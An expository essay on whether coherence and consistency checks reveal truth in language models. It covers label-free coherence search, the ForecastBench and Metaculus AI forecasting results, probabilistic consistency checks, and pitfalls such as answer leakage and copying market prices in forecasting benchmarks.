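Mahbub and colleagues wrote about values, but their result is also relevant to truth. The same search can find a Republican's answers and a Democrat's answers to the same questions, although the two sets often contradict each other. Both sets are coherent, and the model learned both from its training text. A word in the prompt determines which set the search finds. "True" is another such word, and the answers it produces depend on how people have used it in that text.

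Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of when such searches work. They measure the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on by

log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + log P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …,

where P is the pretrained model's probability. A set scores well if each answer is probable given the earlier ones. They prove that, when a developer has some correct labels and wants to extend them to new questions, preferring coherent answers gives the best guaranteed accuracy if P is as close as possible to the source that produced the correct answers. For language models, they argue, the closest available P is the pretrained model. For a search with no labels at all, they have a conjecture and not a proof.

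The theory explains where a search without labels gets its information. According to Qiu and colleagues, the supervision is already embedded in the pretrained model. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the text matches the facts. The old medical model shows what happens when it doesn't. Suppose the search has to settle what causes most ulcers and whether antibiotics cure them.

| Set of answers | Probability of the cause | Probability of the treatment, given the cause | Probability of both |
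|---|---|---|---|
| Stress and acid; antibiotics don't help | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| An infection; antibiotics help | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

Neither set contains a contradiction, and the true one is slightly more coherent, since the treatment follows more surely from the cause. The search still scores the false set higher, by 18 to 1, because the score includes how probable the starting point was given the text.

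So consistency rules out sets of answers that can't all be true, but which of the remaining sets a method finds depends on some other feature. On school mathematics, where most text is correct and nothing else is more prominent, that feature is usually truth. It was political opinion on PolitiFact's comments, the outlook of whichever group the prompt named in the survey experiment, and the word "Banana" in the film reviews. A developer who knows the answers can tell these cases apart, but the methods' own scores look equally good in all of them.

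Limited human help can improve the results if it goes to the right questions. Mahbub and colleagues found that ICM worked less well for some groups, such as Nigerians and Russians, and that human labels helped most on questions where the other labels gave the model little basis for predicting the answer. Someone who wants facts could similarly send the least predictable answers to an expert. But this rule would never send a doctor the old medical model's answer about the cause of ulcers, because that answer would be among the most predictable.

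## Forecasts of events that have not yet happened

An expert who checks a model's answers can share its mistakes. In 1979, for example, any ulcer specialist would have shared a model's mistake about the cause of ulcers. Forecasting avoids this problem because when a model gives a probability for an event next month, neither its training text nor any answer key contains the outcome. Evaluators can score the probability once the outcome is known.

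Suppose someone in 1979 had asked the old medical model whether most patients in a planned trial of antibiotics would still be free of ulcers a year later. The model would have given a low probability, and a successful trial would have exposed the error even if the examiner also believed that stress and acid caused ulcers. But someone would still have needed a reason to run the trial and to ask the model about it.

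Training text can help a model forecast an event because it records how often similar events happened in the past. But nobody has reported the outcome yet, so the model can't succeed just by repeating what it read. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) gives this as one reason its FutureEval tests resist contamination by leaked answers.

### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of 1,000 forecasting questions that software generates and regularly updates. None has a known answer when forecasters submit their predictions. For comparison, language models, members of the public and superforecasters (people with exceptionally good forecasting records) made predictions on 200 of the questions.

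Half the questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Software generates the other half from databases that record share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and the like.

Forecasters answer different questions, so the scoring has to allow for difficulty. On market questions, ForecastBench takes a forecaster's Brier score, subtracts the market's own score on the same questions, and adds back the market's average score over all questions. It then converts the result:

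Brier Index = (1 − √adjusted Brier score) × 100.

Epoch AI describes a scale on which a maximally wrong forecaster scores 0, an uninformed guess scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Dominus (2026) calculates the superforecasters' score on this scale in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the public data. On 57 market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding the overall average of 0.0769 to this difference gives 0.0596, which converts to 75.6 on the scale.

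Superforecasters were still clearly ahead of language models in October 2025, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. By then, the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In early July 2026, the median superforecast still ranked first overall, with an index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. Later that month, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On market questions alone, Cassi's system had moved ahead of superforecasters, and by August it led by 76.6 to 75.6.

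Cassi's system was indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy, but this doesn't mean the two were equally accurate. If they were, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The superforecasters made their predictions only once, in July 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences between questions from different years. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

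Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that developers now know the templates and databases behind the dataset questions, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has an interest in the result, but both objections are sound.

### The Metaculus Cup and the professionals

An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5, 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants forecast events such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict building data centres. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* reports that the organisers scored entrants on how far their forecasts were from the correct answers.

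The strongest AI forecasters combine language models from several companies. The models research different parts of a question and exchange arguments about the answer. These systems use news published up to the day of the forecast.

A tournament win is weak evidence that AI systems forecast better than people, because luck can decide first place when hundreds take part. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches. Its author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen.

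Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which a team of ten AI systems (bots) and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. In the table, a score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
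|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) notes that the latest gap is far too small to show which team was better. Four professionals still beat every individual bot. But the scores show that systems built on language models can come close to the best human forecasters on questions whose answers did not appear in any text.

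### Putting a price on inconsistency

Forecasts also allow a direct measurement of how much consistency reveals about truth. A researcher can check a model's forecasts against one another today and against the outcomes later. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, did this in five steps:

1. Collect questions from forecasting sites and generate others from news articles.
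2. Have GPT-4o write logically related questions, such as the opposite of a question, a paraphrase, or a combination of two questions. For pairs, the model first rates how relevant the questions are to each other, to avoid asking about SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest.
3. Have the model check that the new questions really have the intended logical relation.
4. Ask the forecaster each question separately.
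5. Measure how far the answers break the rules of probability.

For the last step, they treat the forecaster's probabilities as prices and calculate how much a trader could be certain of winning. A trader who moves a price from f to p receives

log p − log f if the event happens, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − f) if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning, and one of them must win. A trader moves both prices to 50%. The trader loses log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, on the winner and gains log(0.5/0.4), or 0.22, on the loser, for a profit of about 0.04 whoever wins. The forecaster's total log-loss would have been lower by the same amount if both forecasts had been 50%, so the measure applies the theorem that incoherent forecasts always have a more accurate coherent alternative.

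For a question and its opposite, with forecasts a and b, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 get an inconsistency score of 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 get 0.057. Each pair should add up to 1, and both are off by 0.10, but the error counts for more when one of the probabilities is close to zero.

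### Three forecasts of the price of oil

Forecasts can be bad even when the guaranteed profit is zero. In an invented example, two forecasters each estimate the chances that a barrel of Brent crude will cost more than $80, more than $90 and more than $100 at the end of the year. The price turns out to be $95.

| Question | Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $80? | Yes | 0.30 | 0.70 |
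| Above $90? | Yes | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Above $100? | No | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Guaranteed profit for a trader | | 0 | 0.013 |
| Brier score | | 0.433 | 0.057 |

Forecaster A is consistent, because the probabilities fall as the price rises. Forecaster B is inconsistent, because B gives oil a higher probability of being above $90 than of being above $80. But B's forecasts are much closer to the outcome. Changing B's first two forecasts to 0.75 would remove the contradiction but improve the Brier score only from 0.057 to 0.055. Checking for contradictions would not correct a consistent forecaster who wrongly expected cheap oil.

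### How well consistency tracked accuracy

Forecasters like A may still be rare in practice. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models from 2024 and compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its later Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together in a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
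|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) stays within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) stays within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency is therefore some evidence of accuracy, but how strong depends on the check. The combined measure accounted for about 38% of the variation in Brier scores on one set of questions and 24% on the other. A second measure of inconsistency, based on how far forecasts differ from what a simulation could produce, had stronger correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

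Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. Error rates on the MMLU exam questions also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Because the study compares forecasters with one another, it doesn't show that a forecast is more likely to be right when it is consistent with the model's other forecasts.

Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that will resolve by 2028. Researchers can score a model on them immediately, but must wait to learn whether the more consistent models were right.

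### Does enforcing consistency improve accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by replacing them with the prices a trader would choose. The new forecasts were more consistent on the rules the procedure enforced, but they did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass several of the checks, including the one for opposites, without knowing anything about the events.

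*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on ForecastBench questions. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, such as a list of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. GPT-5.1 forecast each one separately after searching the web. A smaller model then read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and produced new probabilities. Yuan and colleagues had trained this smaller model on past questions to reduce the Brier score and the contradictions between forecasts while staying close to the original forecasts.

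They compared this trained model with simpler methods on 1,587 questions. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without the special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Replace the forecasts with the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same event | −6.6% | −42% to −53% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −83% to −86% |

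Averaging, which enforces no rule of logic, improved accuracy more than the two methods that removed every contradiction. The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. Replacing forecasts with the nearest consistent set always lowers the total Brier penalty over all the related questions, but Yuan and colleagues scored only the original question, and the penalty on that question can rise.

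The trained model improved both measures, but it had learned from actual outcomes and had access to the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%. A contradiction can show that forecasts need review, but deciding which one to change requires evidence.

Training a model to forecast better can also make its forecasts more consistent, at least by some measures. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model this way and tested it on the checks from Paleka and colleagues. The guaranteed profit a trader could make from the model's inconsistencies fell by 15%, but its forecasts for questions and their opposites became less consistent with each other. Most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) already scored very well on two simple consistency measures, so such checks may become less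 useful for telling good forecasters from bad ones as models improve.

### When the answer leaks

Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often use backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if they had not happened yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which the answers can leak to the model.

The choice of questions can reveal the answer. Someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a model gets this question in 2025 and knows that the examiner already has the answer, it can deduce that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one published dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for the same reason.

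Search engines also leak later information, even when results are restricted by date. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned articles about American politics, a connection that became prominent only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Some pages also carry the wrong date. A model's knowledge can extend past its official cutoff, just as models trained on old text pick up facts from modern footnotes.

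Live questions avoid these leaks, but Yuan and colleagues tested on past questions and relied on date filters to keep later news out of the searches. Any leak would have made the original forecasts look better than they were. A leak would matter less for the comparison between methods, since they all started from the same forecaster.

### Copying the crowd

A live test can still reward a model for repeating other people's forecasts. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline. Dominus calculates that submitting this price unchanged would get a Brier Index of 70.9 on market questions. ForecastBench's baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%.

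Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they could have copied. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters appeared to beat it, and neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the 527 tests. Dominus defends reporting them because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis began.

A good independent forecaster would often arrive at a number close to the market price, so a close match doesn't prove that a model copied it. A copied price can be accurate and well calibrated if the market is, but it reflects what traders believe, so it shows little about what the model could work out where no market exists.

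Betting against the market is a more direct test. FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, bets where that system disagrees with the market price. Its $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% since June, though a few months of profit could easily be luck.

### Many questions, few events

A hundred questions can amount to a single test if one event settles them all. Paleka and Goel imagine asking, for each of 100 cardinals, whether he will become the next pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated whoever wins. A second forecaster gives five favourites 10% each and the other 95 cardinals 0.5% each. If one of the favourites wins, the second forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

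Forecasting contests also reward gambling when many questions share a cause. Suppose the answers to 20 questions all depend on who wins an evenly balanced election. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and is certain to get a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who treats one candidate's victory as certain scores either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5, which is worse because lower scores are better. But if several gamblers enter and back different candidates, one of them will finish first.

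In a small test, a worse forecaster can outscore a better one by chance. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a noisy forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time in a tournament of 50 questions. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single election or pandemic decides the result.

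### Questions that the future won't settle

An AI system that forecasts oil prices well may still do poorly on other kinds of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. That test was about a year old by November 2026, and newer systems may do better. Questions about causes are harder to score, because if a government passes a law, nobody can observe what crime would have been without it.

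We will never get more evidence for or against many claims about the past. A historian's claim becomes a forecast only if someone is about to check it, for instance by opening a sealed archive.

A mathematical conjecture is already true or false, but there is no set date for finding out which. A model can forecast whether someone will publish a proof by 2030, but the conjecture could be true even if no one does. If a proof exists, a developer can check it directly and doesn't need a forecast.

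Answers to questions of value can't be checked against an outcome. If a model forecasts whether a parliament will legalise euthanasia by 2030, people can later compare the forecast with what the parliament did, but the result won't establish whether euthanasia should be legal.
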